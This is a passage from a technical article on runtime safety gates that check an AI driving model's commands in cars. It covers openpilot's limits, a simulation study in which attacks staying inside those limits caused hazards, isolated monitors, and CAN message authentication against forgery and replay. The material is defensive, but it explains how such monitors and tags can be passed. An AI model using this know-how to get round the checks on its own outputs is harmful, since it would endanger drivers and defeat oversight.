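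The same calculation in reverse gives a speed limit for each sensor. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives the example of a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s². It may travel at up to 20 m/s with a laser scanner (LiDAR) that detects obstacles at 20 m, but at only 10 m/s with sonar alone, which reaches 5 m. If the LiDAR fails, the vehicle brakes immediately and switches to the sonar-based check once its speed falls below 10 m/s. Slowing down takes 15 m of the 20 m that the LiDAR last showed to be clear, which leaves the 5 m that the sonar covers.

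The numbers in the slides do not include any delay. With the 0.2 s delay from the motorway example, the two speed limits would fall to about 18 m/s and 8 m/s.

### Rules over a sequence of commands

Commands that each pass every check so far can still contribute to an accident together. Suppose the driving model steers the example car too far left, so that its sideways acceleration is wrong by 0.5 m/s², a sixth of the gate's limit. If the error lasts 2 s, or 200 commands, the car moves ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1 m too far left. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on each side, so it would be over the line.

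Tightening the limit won't help, because 0.5 m/s² is also the correct sideways acceleration for a bend with a radius of 1,800 m. The gate can distinguish the error from a real bend only if it has information about where the road goes.

With that information, the gate can subtract the sideways acceleration the road requires from the one the model commanded, and calculate how far the accumulated difference will move the car. If it intervenes when that distance reaches 0.4 m, it catches the example error after about 1.3 s. The car is then drifting at 0.63 m/s, and a correction of 2.5 m/s² stops the drift within another 0.08 m, well inside the lane.

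Running totals also accumulate measurement errors. A steady sensor error of 0.05 m/s² adds up to the same 0.4 m in 4 s and would trigger a false alarm. The gate has to correct its total regularly against the vehicle's measured position in the lane, so it needs a sensor that can detect the lane.

Some sequence rules can be checked without a view of the road. *Stateful Behavior Inference and Runtime Enforcement for Vehicle Network Security* (Desai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes expected behaviour with state machines, which set out the situations a vehicle can be in and the permitted moves between them. The framework infers one machine for each driving scenario, joins the machines in a hierarchy, and enforces them while the car runs. It also uses each message's electrical or timing characteristics to identify the computer that sent it. The researchers tried the framework on a Toyota Prius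 and in a driving simulator.

A rule of this type could reject a high-torque parking request, which is valid in a car park, unless the car had first slowed down and entered parking mode. It wouldn't catch the 1 m drift, because ordinary lane keeping also consists of small steering commands. A machine inferred from normal driving may not contain rare but correct actions, such as a hard swerve around a child, so someone has to add those by hand.

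### openpilot's gate

openpilot's panda relies mostly on limits for each command and on the driver's permission. The board starts up silent. According to *opendbc*, comma.ai's project page for its car-interface code, it sends nothing to the car until software selects a safety mode. A mode that allows all output exists for development, but comma.ai disables it in released firmware, so anyone who wants it has to compile and install their own.

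Within a safety mode, the code allows or blocks a subset of messages depending on a variable named controls_allowed. Cruise control grants this permission, and pressing the brake pedal withdraws it. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that pressing the accelerator also withdraws it in the standard version, although an option lets the driver accelerate without disengaging. The current *Safety* page lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button as required ways to disengage.

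In cars that accept steering commands as torque, the safety code can limit how much torque is requested, how fast it changes, and how much it works against the driver's hands. Zhou and colleagues report that a driver could override the steering with less than 3 Nm of extra torque. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 3 Nm is about the force of a 1.6 kg bag hanging from the rim.

comma.ai also restricts itself to the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance. The steering system's own limits on those messages then apply as well, and they would catch some mistakes in the panda's code.

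The code is small enough to test heavily. The *opendbc* page describes automatic checks against MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C programs in safety-critical systems, and unit tests for each supported type of car. The tests must run every line of the safety code. comma.ai also runs a mutation test, which plants errors to see whether the MISRA C checks find them.

Tests that run every line of the code can still pass when a limit is wrong. If a programmer writes 3 m/s² where the limit should be 2 m/s², and the test also uses 3 m/s² as the correct value, the test will pass. These tests also do not prove that the board in a particular car still contains the tested code.

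### Whether openpilot's safety depends on the neural network

comma.ai draws a strong conclusion from this design: "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Functional safety is the engineering term for freedom from unreasonable risk when electronic systems malfunction. In that sense the claim is largely right. If someone replaced the driving model with a random number generator, the panda would still keep each command within its limits, and the brake pedal would still end the automation.

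But full steering within those limits can still move the car 1 m sideways in 0.9 s, so they are safe only if the driver reacts in time. Zhou and colleagues use an average driver reaction time of 2.5 s. If the same sideways acceleration continued for that long, the car would move 7.7 m, about two motorway lanes. The panda guarantees that the driver can overpower the steering motor, but if the driver reacts late, the car may already be in another lane.

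How often the driver has to pass this test depends on the neural network. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that "unexpected steering may occur" and that the system may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers. The panda's limits don't make the car avoid obstacles.

A better network may even make the driver worse at catching its errors. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that people stop watching for errors they rarely see, and that expecting them to react instantly to infrequent misbehaviour is asking them "to be superhuman". It calls for solid evidence that drivers are attentive and can react quickly enough. comma.ai mainly addresses this with driver monitoring, in which a separate neural network estimates from camera images whether the driver is looking at the road.

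There is also less hand-written code than before between the driving model and the panda. Earlier versions of openpilot had an optimiser that turned the model's predicted path into a trajectory the car could follow. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, comma.ai has removed this optimiser for steering, in both training and driving, and for speed in one mode. comma.ai never counted the optimiser as a safety mechanism in its argument, but removing it makes a strange output from the model more likely to reach the panda unaltered.

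The claim therefore holds for sudden, violent commands, but the model can still cause a crash.

### An experiment with commands inside the limits

Zhou and colleagues examined this gap in 2022. They connected openpilot to CARLA, a driving simulator, and had the car, travelling at 60 mph (27 m/s), approach a slower vehicle. Their software altered the acceleration, braking or steering commands when traffic conditions made this dangerous, while keeping every altered value within openpilot's limits. They ran 1,440 simulations with six types of alteration and four behaviour patterns for the vehicle ahead. A simulated driver took control 2.5 s after an alert or a visible anomaly.

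The altered commands led to a hazard in 1,201 runs, or 83.4%. A hazard meant getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. In 1,197 of those runs openpilot gave no alert, and 641 runs ended in a collision. Runs without interference produced no hazards. When the timing and duration were random and the values somewhat larger, only 39.8% of runs led to a hazard, so the timing of a wrong command mattered more than its size.

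Hazards caused by steering gave the driver the least time to react. They developed in about 1.4 s on average, well before a driver with a 2.5 s reaction time could respond. The road layout contributed, because the car started near the right-hand guardrail. Steering right caused a hazard in every run, compared with 37.5% of runs for steering left.

The result for acceleration is less convincing. Those hazards took 5 s on average to develop, long enough for many drivers to see the gap closing and brake. The simulated driver watched for alerts, commands beyond the limits, and speeds more than 10% above the cruise setting, but didn't react to the vehicle ahead getting closer. Because the altered commands stayed within the limits, this driver had almost no reason to intervene and prevented a hazard in just one run. Even without interference, the simulated car crossed lane lines about once every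 two seconds, far more often than a real installation should.

The simulations also did not include the panda or its firmware. Zhou and colleagues instead treated the panda's limits as constraints on the altered values. The experiment supports the general point that a gate can pass a dangerous sequence of individually acceptable commands. It cannot show that a real panda in a real car would have passed these commands, and the 83.4% figure does not estimate risk on the road.

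Zhou and colleagues recommended automatic safety checks at the last stage before the actuators. openpilot's safety checks have changed since the version they tested. In 2025, openpilot added limits on sideways acceleration and jerk. These control the car's movement more directly than limits on steering angle did, but a steady error of 0.5 m/s² still passes. Forks of openpilot that change the safety code must now keep the full set of tests and add new ones for their changes.

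A better rule could draw on the study, which lists acceleration as unsafe when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and is less than 2 or 3 s behind it. At 27 m/s, a gap of 2 s is 54 m. A gate that enforced this rule could block most of the dangerous acceleration in the experiment, provided it had a distance measurement that the intruder could not alter.

### Running the monitor beside the model

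A gate that measures distances and follows lanes needs more computing power than a simple board provides, so designers are tempted to run it on the same computer as the AI model. The gate then has to keep working whatever happens to the model's software. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into separate virtual computers.

One virtual computer, the rich domain, ran the neural network under Linux. The other, the safe domain, held the monitor, the safe controller and the connection to the motors. The network could send a proposed command to the safe domain but could not control the motors directly. Each domain had its own processor cores and memory, so the monitor should keep running even if the rich domain crashes or an intruder gets into it.

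In the pendulum experiment, the researchers pushed the pole until the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which rebalanced the pole, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also treated a late output from the network as a fault. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest output took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available. Linux doesn't guarantee an upper limit on this time, which is a good reason to monitor it.

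The second test used a small rover in a corridor about 20 m long. Because it was hard to write equations for everything the rover might meet, the monitor used three zones around it, based on LiDAR distances. The outer two zones capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person confirmed it could continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within its 100 ms cycle.

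To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the speed that the network could request. The rover began to weave, but the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision or a safety stop.

These results show that the switching works on real hardware, but the experiment was a weak test of security. Nesti and colleagues concede that their attack "might not be a proper cyber-attack". It changed the network's output through a channel they had built for the purpose, and nobody tried to break out of the rich domain. Three of the seven authors also have financial ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. The rover's top speed was 3 m/s, a tenth of the example car's, so at equal deceleration it stops in a hundredth of the distance. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the frontal ones to avoid frequent false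 stops in a corridor 2 m wide, and a designer would face the same compromise on a narrow road.

The slides by de Niz describe a related design called mixed-trust computation. The complex software runs in an untrusted virtual machine, while the enforcer, the part that replaces unsafe actions, runs inside a hypervisor with verified memory protection. The design also reserves time for the enforcer. If a command is due every 10 ms and the enforcer needs up to 1 ms, the untrusted software must deliver its output within 9 ms. If it misses that deadline, the enforcer acts without it, so a model that hangs cannot use up the time needed for a safe response.

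### Separate checks in production cars

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, has a separate check in the form of a classical safety stack that runs beside the learned planner. NVIDIA builds the stack on Halos, its safety system for vehicles, and also intends it to add redundancy. The trade publication Just Auto describes the car's driving software as "Level 2++" point-to-point assistance, so a driver still supervises.

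The term "classical" distinguishes the safety stack from the end-to-end model, but a stack built from hand-written rules may still use neural networks to detect cars and lanes. An assessor would need to establish which limits the stack enforces, whether it can override the model or only provides a second assessment, and where it gets its information about the road.

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, uses a learned check instead. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. Waymo (2026) calls this layer AI-based and says it monitors every proposed trajectory. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, said Waymo uses this layer because even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

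A learned monitor can judge situations that nobody has managed to put into rules, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. But engineers cannot work out how it will behave by reading it, as they could with rules, so the safety argument has to rest on testing. If the monitor learned from the same driving data as the planner, both may also be wrong about the same rare scene. A small rule-based gate after the learned monitor would at least enforce basic physical limits independently of both.

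A monitor that checks whole trajectories instead of single commands can detect the 1 m drift before it happens. A trajectory that covers the next 4 s includes the drift, and the monitor can compare the whole trajectory with the lane and other traffic. But other software still has to turn the approved trajectory into steering and braking commands, and a fault or an intruder in that software can produce commands that don't follow it. The gate near the actuators therefore has to check that each command matches the approved trajectory.

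### When the gate and the model share sensors

Suppose the camera software mistakes the side of a white lorry 60 m away for bright sky and reports 200 m of clear road. The driving model keeps the vehicle's speed at 30 m/s. The gate, working as designed, compares the 83 m of clear road it requires with the 200 m reported by the same camera software and passes the command.

A silent failure, in Or's terminology, occurs when a system approves an action that is actually unsafe, or approves one on insufficient evidence, without crashing or raising an alarm. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, but a hidden pallet leaves it only 0.8 m of reliable clearance. A stopping-distance check that uses an out-of-date map would still pass. The gate Or proposes would first test whether the information about the surroundings is reliable, then test the action. If the command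 didn't pass, the gate would change it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person.

Or argues that none of the research fields in the review fully supplies such a gate. The review organises the problem but doesn't present a tested product, and its author runs a company. Readers can accept the underlying point without special trust in the review, though, because nothing in the formula for stopping distance could reveal a false distance.

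The rover has the same weakness. Nesti and colleagues kept the camera out of the monitor because LiDAR measures distance directly and needs no learned software to interpret it. But the neural network steered using the same three LiDAR distances as the monitor. If the scanner overestimated the distance to a wall, the network and the monitor would both be wrong. The researchers recorded no such failure. They recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

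Adding a second type of sensor to the gate helps, but less than multiplying the two sensors' miss rates would suggest. If a camera misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000, a radar misses one in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same vehicle once in 10 million encounters. But if heavy spray hides the vehicle from both sensors once in 100,000 encounters, they will both miss it about a hundred times as often. The designer has to look for shared causes of failure, including mounting position, power supply and software, before claiming any benefit from the second sensor.

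The gate also needs a rule for when the two sensors disagree. If it acts on the shorter distance, it can still brake for a lorry that one sensor misses, but a false radar echo from a bridge can also make the car brake hard with a van close behind. Anyone able to create such echoes could cause this braking deliberately.

Wheel-speed and inertial sensors measure the car's own motion without relying on a view of the road. A gate that uses only these sensors can keep sideways acceleration below 3 m/s² even if the camera data is wrong, but it will still pass a smooth, gentle series of commands that drives the car into the back of a lorry.

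## Rejecting forged, repeated and late commands

To prevent commands from bypassing the gate, the steering and brake controllers can refuse any driving command that lacks a cryptographic tag from the gate. The gate needs to check the commands it receives in the same way, so that another program or device can't pose as the driving model. These tags expose forged commands and old commands that someone has recorded and resent, but they are much less effective against genuine commands that arrive late.

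### What checksums and counters catch

Safety engineers already add check data to important messages. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes shared software standards, defines several "end-to-end" profiles for this. According to *Full-protocol safety analysis of CINNAMON*, by Dariz, Costantino and Matteucci, the first profile adds an 8-bit checksum, a 4-bit counter and a number that identifies the data. The receiver also times the gaps between messages.

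Together these catch accidental faults in transmission. If the brake controller in the example car receives commands 5, 6 and 8, it can detect that 7 is missing. If a faulty gateway sends 6 twice, the second copy doesn't advance the counter, so the controller drops it.

As with CAN's own checksum, none of this involves a secret, so a forger can supply valid check data.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. Someone without the key can only guess the tag. A MAC alone doesn't stop a recorded message from being repeated, because the recorded tag is still valid. The tag must therefore also cover a freshness value, which is a counter or timestamp that never repeats under the same key.

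A MAC also changes when noise flips a bit, so a designer short of space may want to drop the separate checksum, as CINNAMON, the protocol that Dariz and colleagues analysed, does. They point out that how well a MAC detects random errors varies with the key and the message. On average, the chance of missing an error equals the chance of guessing the tag, but in the worst case the MAC gives no protection. A checksum's performance doesn't depend on a key, which makes it easier to use in a safety calculation.

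### How SecOC builds and checks a tag

The industry's usual method is Secure Onboard Communication, or SecOC. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) sets out what the sender does:

1. It joins together a 16-bit number for the type of message, the command itself and the complete freshness value.
2. It calculates the MAC over all of this.
3. It appends the last few bits of the freshness value and the first few bits of the MAC to the command.
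4. It increments the counter for the next message.

The number in step 1 stops anyone from moving a valid tag from one type of message to another that uses the same key. Sending only part of the freshness value in step 3 saves space, but the receiver then has to work out the rest.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024), the companion document for software developers, gives a rule for reconstructing a single counter from its last digits. To use a decimal example, suppose the sender transmits only the last two digits, and the receiver last accepted message 5,037. If the next message carries 41, the receiver takes the counter to be 5,041. If it carries 12, which is lower than 37, the count must have passed the next hundred, so the receiver uses 5,112. It then calculates the MAC with that number and accepts the command only if the result matches the tag.

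If someone replays message 5,037, it carries 37. Because 5,037 is not above the last accepted value, the receiver uses 5,137 to check the tag. The sender calculated the tag with 5,037, so the check fails. A replayed message is no more likely to pass than one with a random tag.

When a check fails, the receiver may try again with the next possible value, here 5,237. If the check still fails after a set number of retries, the receiver drops the message. Retries help it recover after a long gap, but each one also gives a guessed tag another chance to pass.

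AUTOSAR also defines settings that pass a message on despite a failed check, or skip the check. Assessors should confirm how the carmaker has set them in the production software. If one of these settings is active in the steering controller, the controller will act on forged messages even though every genuine message carries a valid tag.

### The three profiles

AUTOSAR offers three ready-made combinations of lengths. All of them use the same MAC algorithm with a 128-bit key.

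| Profile | MAC bits sent | Freshness bits sent | Room left in an 8-byte CAN frame | Detects replays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 4 bytes | Yes |
| 2 | 24 | None | 5 bytes | No |
| 3, for CAN | 28 | 4, from a 64-bit value | 4 bytes | Yes |

Profile 2 is a poor choice for steering or braking because it uses no freshness value, so a recorded braking request stays valid until someone changes the key. AUTOSAR permits this profile only where the sender and receiver have no synchronised freshness value.

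Profiles 1 and 3 both add 32 bits. Profile 3 gives four more bits to the tag, which makes a correct guess 16 times less likely. But its counter fragment is shorter, so the receiver loses synchronization after fewer missing messages.

All three tags are short. AUTOSAR notes that NIST, the US standards institute, considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and that shorter tags need an expert's judgement. A 64-bit tag would fill a classic CAN frame and leave no room for the command, so AUTOSAR lets the sender put the tag in a second frame. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* (Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson, 2019) recommends a 44-bit tag and 20 bits of freshness for that arrangement. Sending the tag separately doubles the number of frames, and the receiver has to hold each command until its tag arrives.

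### How long guessing takes

Suppose someone without the key sends the brake controller 100 forged requests a second, each with a random tag. A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values. On average one guess will succeed after that many attempts, which takes 47 hours. With 28 bits it takes 31 days. These figures move a long way with the assumptions:

| Average time to succeed | 24-bit tag | 28-bit tag |
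|---|---|---|
| 100 guesses a second, one check each | 47 hours | 31 days |
| The same, but the receiver retries each message twice | 16 hours | 10 days |
| 7,400 guesses a second, one check each | 38 minutes | 10 hours |
| 100 guesses a second, but harm needs two successes in a row | 89,000 years | 23 million years |

The message rate in the third row is about the most a 1 Mbit/s bus can carry. An attack at that rate would crowd out almost all other traffic and be easy to notice, but the receiver shouldn't depend on someone noticing. It can limit the messages it checks per interval to the number the real sender produces, which holds the attacker to the rates in the first two rows.

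The last row shows the main reason short tags are tolerable for driving commands. One forged braking request barely slows the example car before the next genuine command replaces it. An attacker would need 100 consecutive successful forgeries to cause a full second of false braking.

That argument fails for any message that needs to be accepted only once to do harm. An attacker who guesses the tag on a single diagnostic request could switch off steering assistance. AUTOSAR lets engineers choose the tag length for each type of message, so they should give such requests a much longer tag than a steering command that the gate renews every 10 ms.

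Counting failed MAC checks also helps guard against forgery. AUTOSAR defines a security event for these failures that records the type of message involved. If the brake controller stopped accepting requests after ten failures, an attacker's chance of getting a forged request past a 24-bit tag would be about 1 in 1.7 million. But anyone able to send ten bad messages could then cut off automated braking, which is itself a hazard. Genuine messages could also trigger the cutoff, because they can fail the check, possibly hundreds of times after a restart.

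### When sender and receiver lose step

A 4-bit fragment of a simple message counter can distinguish 16 messages. At 100 messages a second, the steering controller can follow the count through a gap of about 160 ms. After a longer gap, it calculates the wrong counter value and rejects every genuine command until it resynchronises with the sender.

AUTOSAR's example for this scheme leaves a smaller margin. It builds the freshness value from three counters. The trip counter goes up each time the car starts, the reset counter goes up at regular intervals, and the message counter goes up with every message and restarts when the reset counter advances. Two of the four transmitted bits come from the reset counter and two from the message counter, so the message counter bits can distinguish only four messages, which span 40 ms.

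Rosenstatter and Olovsson, of Chalmers University of Technology, and Sandberg, of Volvo Trucks, calculated how long a receiver can take to recover. With two retries, it recovers if it gets any of the next 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 messages. Twelve messages take 240 ms at the 50 messages a second in their example, and 120 ms at 100. If the receiver misses all twelve, it must wait for a synchronisation message, which carries the trip and reset counters in full. With an 8-bit message counter, the wait can last 255 messages. At 100 messages a second that is 2.6 seconds, during which the example car covers 77 m.

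A limit of ten failures would therefore cut off the channel after an ordinary restart. A limit of 300 would keep the channel open during the wait. With three checks per message, an attacker would then have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of guessing a 28-bit tag before reaching the limit.

Under Profile 3, a receiver that has lost the count can't request resynchronisation. Rosenstatter and colleagues propose a fourth profile in which it can. They tested it with a sender and two receivers on a CAN bus, making the sender's counter jump by 100 to break the synchronisation. Recovery took 25 ms on average, the time of two or three commands. Periodic synchronisation messages alone would have to go out at least 20 times a second to match that. Traffic used only 14% of the test bus's capacity, so recovery may be slower on a busy production network, although the researchers expect the exchange to fit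 within 20 ms if the messages have suitable priorities.

They also advise against having one computer manage freshness for the whole car, and prefer to let each sender manage its own. If a central computer failed, the steering and brake controllers could lose the count together. Under the functional safety standard, they write, the most critical functions would need a second central manager with different hardware and software.

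AUTOSAR warns that once any of the three counters reaches its maximum, receivers can no longer detect replays, although communication continues. A 16-bit reset counter that advances every second reaches its maximum after 18 hours of continuous running, and Rosenstatter and colleagues mention that some computers in heavy vehicles stay on for days. A 24-bit reset counter, the longest permitted, lasts 194 days at the same rate.

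### Remembering the counter through a reboot

If the steering controller keeps its counter only in volatile memory, a power cut resets it. Old recorded commands then have counters that look new, and their authentication tags are still valid. Someone who can interrupt the controller's power can cause this deliberately.

AUTOSAR's three-counter scheme deals with this by storing the trip counter in permanent memory. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026) describes a hardware design from November 2026 that stores a single counter instead. It runs on CAN FD, a newer version of CAN that carries up to 64 bytes per frame. Ascon-AEAD128, a compact cipher that NIST standardised in 2025, encrypts each message and produces its tag. Every frame holds 46 bytes of data, the last 16 bits of a 48-bit counter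 and a full 128-bit tag, which is too long to guess in practice.

Saving the counter after every frame would soon wear out the flash memory, so about once every 1,024 frames each side saves a bound ahead of the current count. Suppose the receiver last accepted frame 5,000 and its saved bound is 6,144. After a power cut, it starts from 6,144 and rejects any frame with a lower number, including every frame recorded before the cut. The sender also restarts from its own saved bound, so it never uses a number twice.

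The researchers tested replay on a real bus with a separate adapter that had no key. The adapter recorded ten commands for 75% engine torque during simulated motorway acceleration, then sent them again during city braking, when the genuine commands were for zero torque. An unprotected receiver acted on all ten, while the protected one rejected them and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands.

In simulation, the protection added about 1.3 µs of processing per frame, which is negligible compared with a 10 ms command interval. The longer frame adds more time, occupying the bus for about 386 µs, 2.5 times as long as the bare 8-byte command. The security circuits used 2,549 lookup tables (the basic logic units of a programmable chip), roughly an eighth of those on the prototype's small chip.

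If only the receiver restarts, it can reject genuine commands. In the example above, the sender carries on from 5,001, and the receiver rejects 1,144 genuine frames before the count passes its bound. In the worst case it rejects 1,536. At 100 commands a second, a steering controller would then reject every command from the gate for 15 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 460 m. Saving a bound every 16 frames cuts the worst case to 24 frames, about a quarter of a second, but wears out the flash memory 64 times as fast. By the researchers' method of calculation, the memory would last 47 days of continuous use instead of 8.3 years.

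A designer could instead let the restarted receiver send a request for the sender to jump past its bound, much as the fourth profile does. The prototype has no such request. It also cannot recover if the sender restarts about 64 times without the receiver accepting anything, because the sender's counter has then moved beyond the range that 16 bits can resolve.

The hardware tests left out the most important case here, in which one end has to catch up with the other, because both ends ran on one chip with a shared clock and power supply and restarted together. The researchers tried replay after a reboot only in simulation, where the receiver rejected all 1,695 attempts. Anyone who can rewrite the flash memory can restore an old bound, so the memory needs protection, as the key does.

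### Changing the route instead of the counter

*Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (Kulkarni and Ramadwar, 2026) describes a defense against replayed messages. Each protected message passes through several computers on its way to the receiver, and the expected route keeps changing. All the computers pick the current route from the same list of 500, using a shared formula whose inputs include the time, the gear and the engine speed. A recorded message names its old route, so it should fail when someone sends it later.

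In their simulation, a replay came 50 steps after the recording. The researchers varied how many steps the computers' clocks could disagree before a receiver rejected a message:

| Tolerance in steps | Replays accepted | Genuine messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | Under 0.5% |

The first row looks better than it is, because the 0.2% comes from a run with perfect clocks and the 8% from one with timing errors. The comparison with ordinary CAN is also idealised, because Kulkarni and Ramadwar assumed, rather than measured, that a network with fixed routes accepts nearly every replay. They say this assumption does not describe any production vehicle.

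Even a 0.2% success rate is high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 500 chance, an attacker sending 100 replays a second would get one through about every five seconds. Against a 24-bit MAC and counter, the same attacker would need 47 hours on average. At a tolerance of one step, the car would also reject two of its own commands every second. Each command needs about three extra transmissions on a three-hop route, and the simulation did not model the added load and delay. The researchers present the method as an addition to SecOC, and these numbers don't justify using it as a replacement.

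### New commands that are too old

A receiver can use a counter to check that it has not accepted a message before, but not to check when the sender produced it. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha say that the receiver in their own design "checks order, not age", and they did not test late delivery.

Suppose a gateway sits between the gate and the steering controller, and its queue has grown until every command waits half a second. The commands still arrive in order, 10 ms apart, and pass the counter and tag checks because their counters are unused and their tags are valid. At 30 m/s, the car is using steering commands meant for a position 15 m behind it. A check on the gaps between messages may also miss the delay if the queue grew slowly. If each command waits 0.1 ms longer than the one before, the gaps are 10.1 ms, which looks normal, but after 100 seconds the commands are a second late. An intruder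 who controls the gateway can produce the same delay deliberately.

A timestamp lets the receiver reject late commands. AUTOSAR allows the freshness value to be a time shared by all the computers, with a window of acceptable ages. Both sides already have the time, so the sender can transmit only part of it, which helps the message fit in a short CAN frame. If the clocks agree to within 1 ms and a command normally arrives within 5 ms, a 10 ms window leaves some margin and still rejects commands delayed by half a second in a queue.

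If a command's timestamp is valid for 10 ms, a copy sent within that time would still look recent. AUTOSAR addresses this by combining the timestamp with a small counter in the message. The counter only has to avoid repeating while the timestamp is valid. At 100 commands a second, a 4-bit counter repeats every 160 ms, which is long enough. This method relies on a shared clock. Someone who can turn the receiver's clock back can make old commands acceptable again, so the messages that set the clock also need authentication tags.

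The receiver also needs a timeout for when valid commands stop arriving. If the steering controller has received no valid command for 50 ms, or five intervals, it should treat the last one as expired. Otherwise it could keep holding the steering angle for a bend that the car has already left.

None of these checks detects an outdated camera image. If the camera software freezes, the driving model may keep producing commands from the last image it received, each with a new counter, a current timestamp and a valid MAC.

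To catch this, the command has to carry the capture time of the oldest image behind it, and the MAC has to cover that time. The gate can then reject commands based on images more than, say, 100 ms old. The example car travels 3 m in that time. If the clocks are not synchronised, the gate can check a frame number instead. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second supplies a new one every five commands, so ten commands in a row with the same frame number mean that something has stopped.

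The software should attach the capture time to each image when it arrives and keep that time with the data through the model. If a program instead looks up the latest image time just before sending a command, it may put a newer image's time on a decision based on an older one.

An intruder on the AI computer can write any capture time into a command. The camera could make this harder by sending its own authenticated list of frame numbers and capture times to the gate. The gate would then accept only commands that refer to a recent, real image. This still wouldn't prove that the model used the image.

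The gate can also make a late command look new. AUTOSAR describes gateways that check the tag on an incoming message and put a new one on the outgoing message, and a gate between the AI computer and the actuators has to do the same. A command that waited 300 ms before reaching the gate would then leave it with a new counter and timestamp. The gate therefore has to check the command's age just before creating the new tag, or copy the capture time into the outgoing message so that the steering controller can check it too. A 16-bit time in milliseconds takes two of the four bytes that Profile 3 leaves for the command, which is a strong argument for using CAN FD on this link.

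### When several computers share a key

With a MAC, the receiver checks a tag with the same key the sender used to create it, so any computer that can check a message can also forge one. Dariz and colleagues state that a valid tag identifies the sender only if no other computer uses that key.

In *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios*, Cena, Seno and Scanzio (2025) give wheel speed as an example. The anti-lock brakes need it, the dashboard displays it, and the multimedia system may use it to adjust the volume. If all of them share one key, an intruder on the multimedia system can pose as the wheel sensors and mislead the brakes. A gate with a speed-dependent steering limit has the same weakness, because a falsely low speed loosens the limit even though every tag is valid.

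The simplest remedy for commands is to use a separate key for each controller. The gate in the example car sends requests to the steering, brake and motor controllers, so it needs three keys, each shared with one controller. An intruder on the brake controller could then forge requests only to that controller, which the intruder already controls. The dashboard has none of these keys, so it can display the steering request but cannot check it.

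This works less well for wheel speed, because the sensor's computer would have to send a separate message, or at least a separate tag, to each reader. Cena and colleagues object to the extra traffic. Digital signatures would solve the problem in principle, because the sender signs with a private key and the readers hold only a public one. But the sender can't shorten a signature as it can a MAC, because a receiver needs the whole signature. A common type takes 64 bytes, which fills an entire CAN FD frame. *Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) also rules out signatures on CAN because they need too much computation.

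Cena and colleagues propose adding a chain of one-time keys to the shared key. The sender starts with a random number and applies a one-way function repeatedly to produce a series of keys. It gives all the receivers the last key in advance, then works backwards through the series, putting one key in each message. A receiver applies the function to the new key and checks that the result is the previous key. Other members of the group can also make this check, but they can't reverse the function to find the next key.

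If messages go missing, the receiver applies the function several times to catch up. The researchers calculate that, with two overlapping chains, the scheme can tolerate the loss of up to 511 messages in a row (about five seconds at 100 messages a second) and needs 32 kB of memory in the sender. They have not yet published a full test of its performance.

The scheme fails if a device between sender and receiver can hold a message back, because that device could extract the key and attach it to a false message. Cena and colleagues discount this risk because they assume that the devices joining the networks cannot plausibly be reprogrammed to do this. Researchers altered the gateway's firmware in both the Jeep and Tesla cases, which counts against that assumption. The method is safer between computers on the same bus, where every receiver gets a message at the same moment.

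Caiba, a system that Wagner and colleagues built, instead adds a dedicated device called the authenticator to the bus. The authenticator monitors each message and changes the message's tag while the frame is still being transmitted. Receivers get a valid tag only if the message came from its proper sender. The authenticator can't produce valid tags by itself, so an intruder would gain little by taking over that device alone. Receivers that already use SecOC need no changes, and the tag takes no extra space or time.

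In a prototype, Caiba worked for more than 99.99% of messages, a rate the researchers compare to that of ordinary CAN. At 100 commands a second, this would mean losing less than one command every 100 seconds on average, which would hardly affect a steering controller that tolerates a few missing messages. A failed authenticator would be far more serious, because no protected message on that bus would carry a valid tag.

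## Detecting tampering with the gate, its keys and the model

A steering controller that accepts only tagged commands relies on the gate to check them, so tampering with the gate can let unsafe commands through. In the example car, the limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration is one number in the gate's memory. If someone changes it to 30, the tightest turn the gate permits at 30 m/s shrinks from a radius of 300 m to 30 m, and the gate attaches a valid tag to every command in that range.

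Several things have to be intact for the gate's decisions to count:

| Part | What a change could do | Main check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate's code | The gate signs every command it receives | Secure boot | Flaws in the code the maker signed; changes in memory after start-up |
| Its limits and calibration | The gate approves violent turns | A signed settings file | A wrong value that the maker signed |
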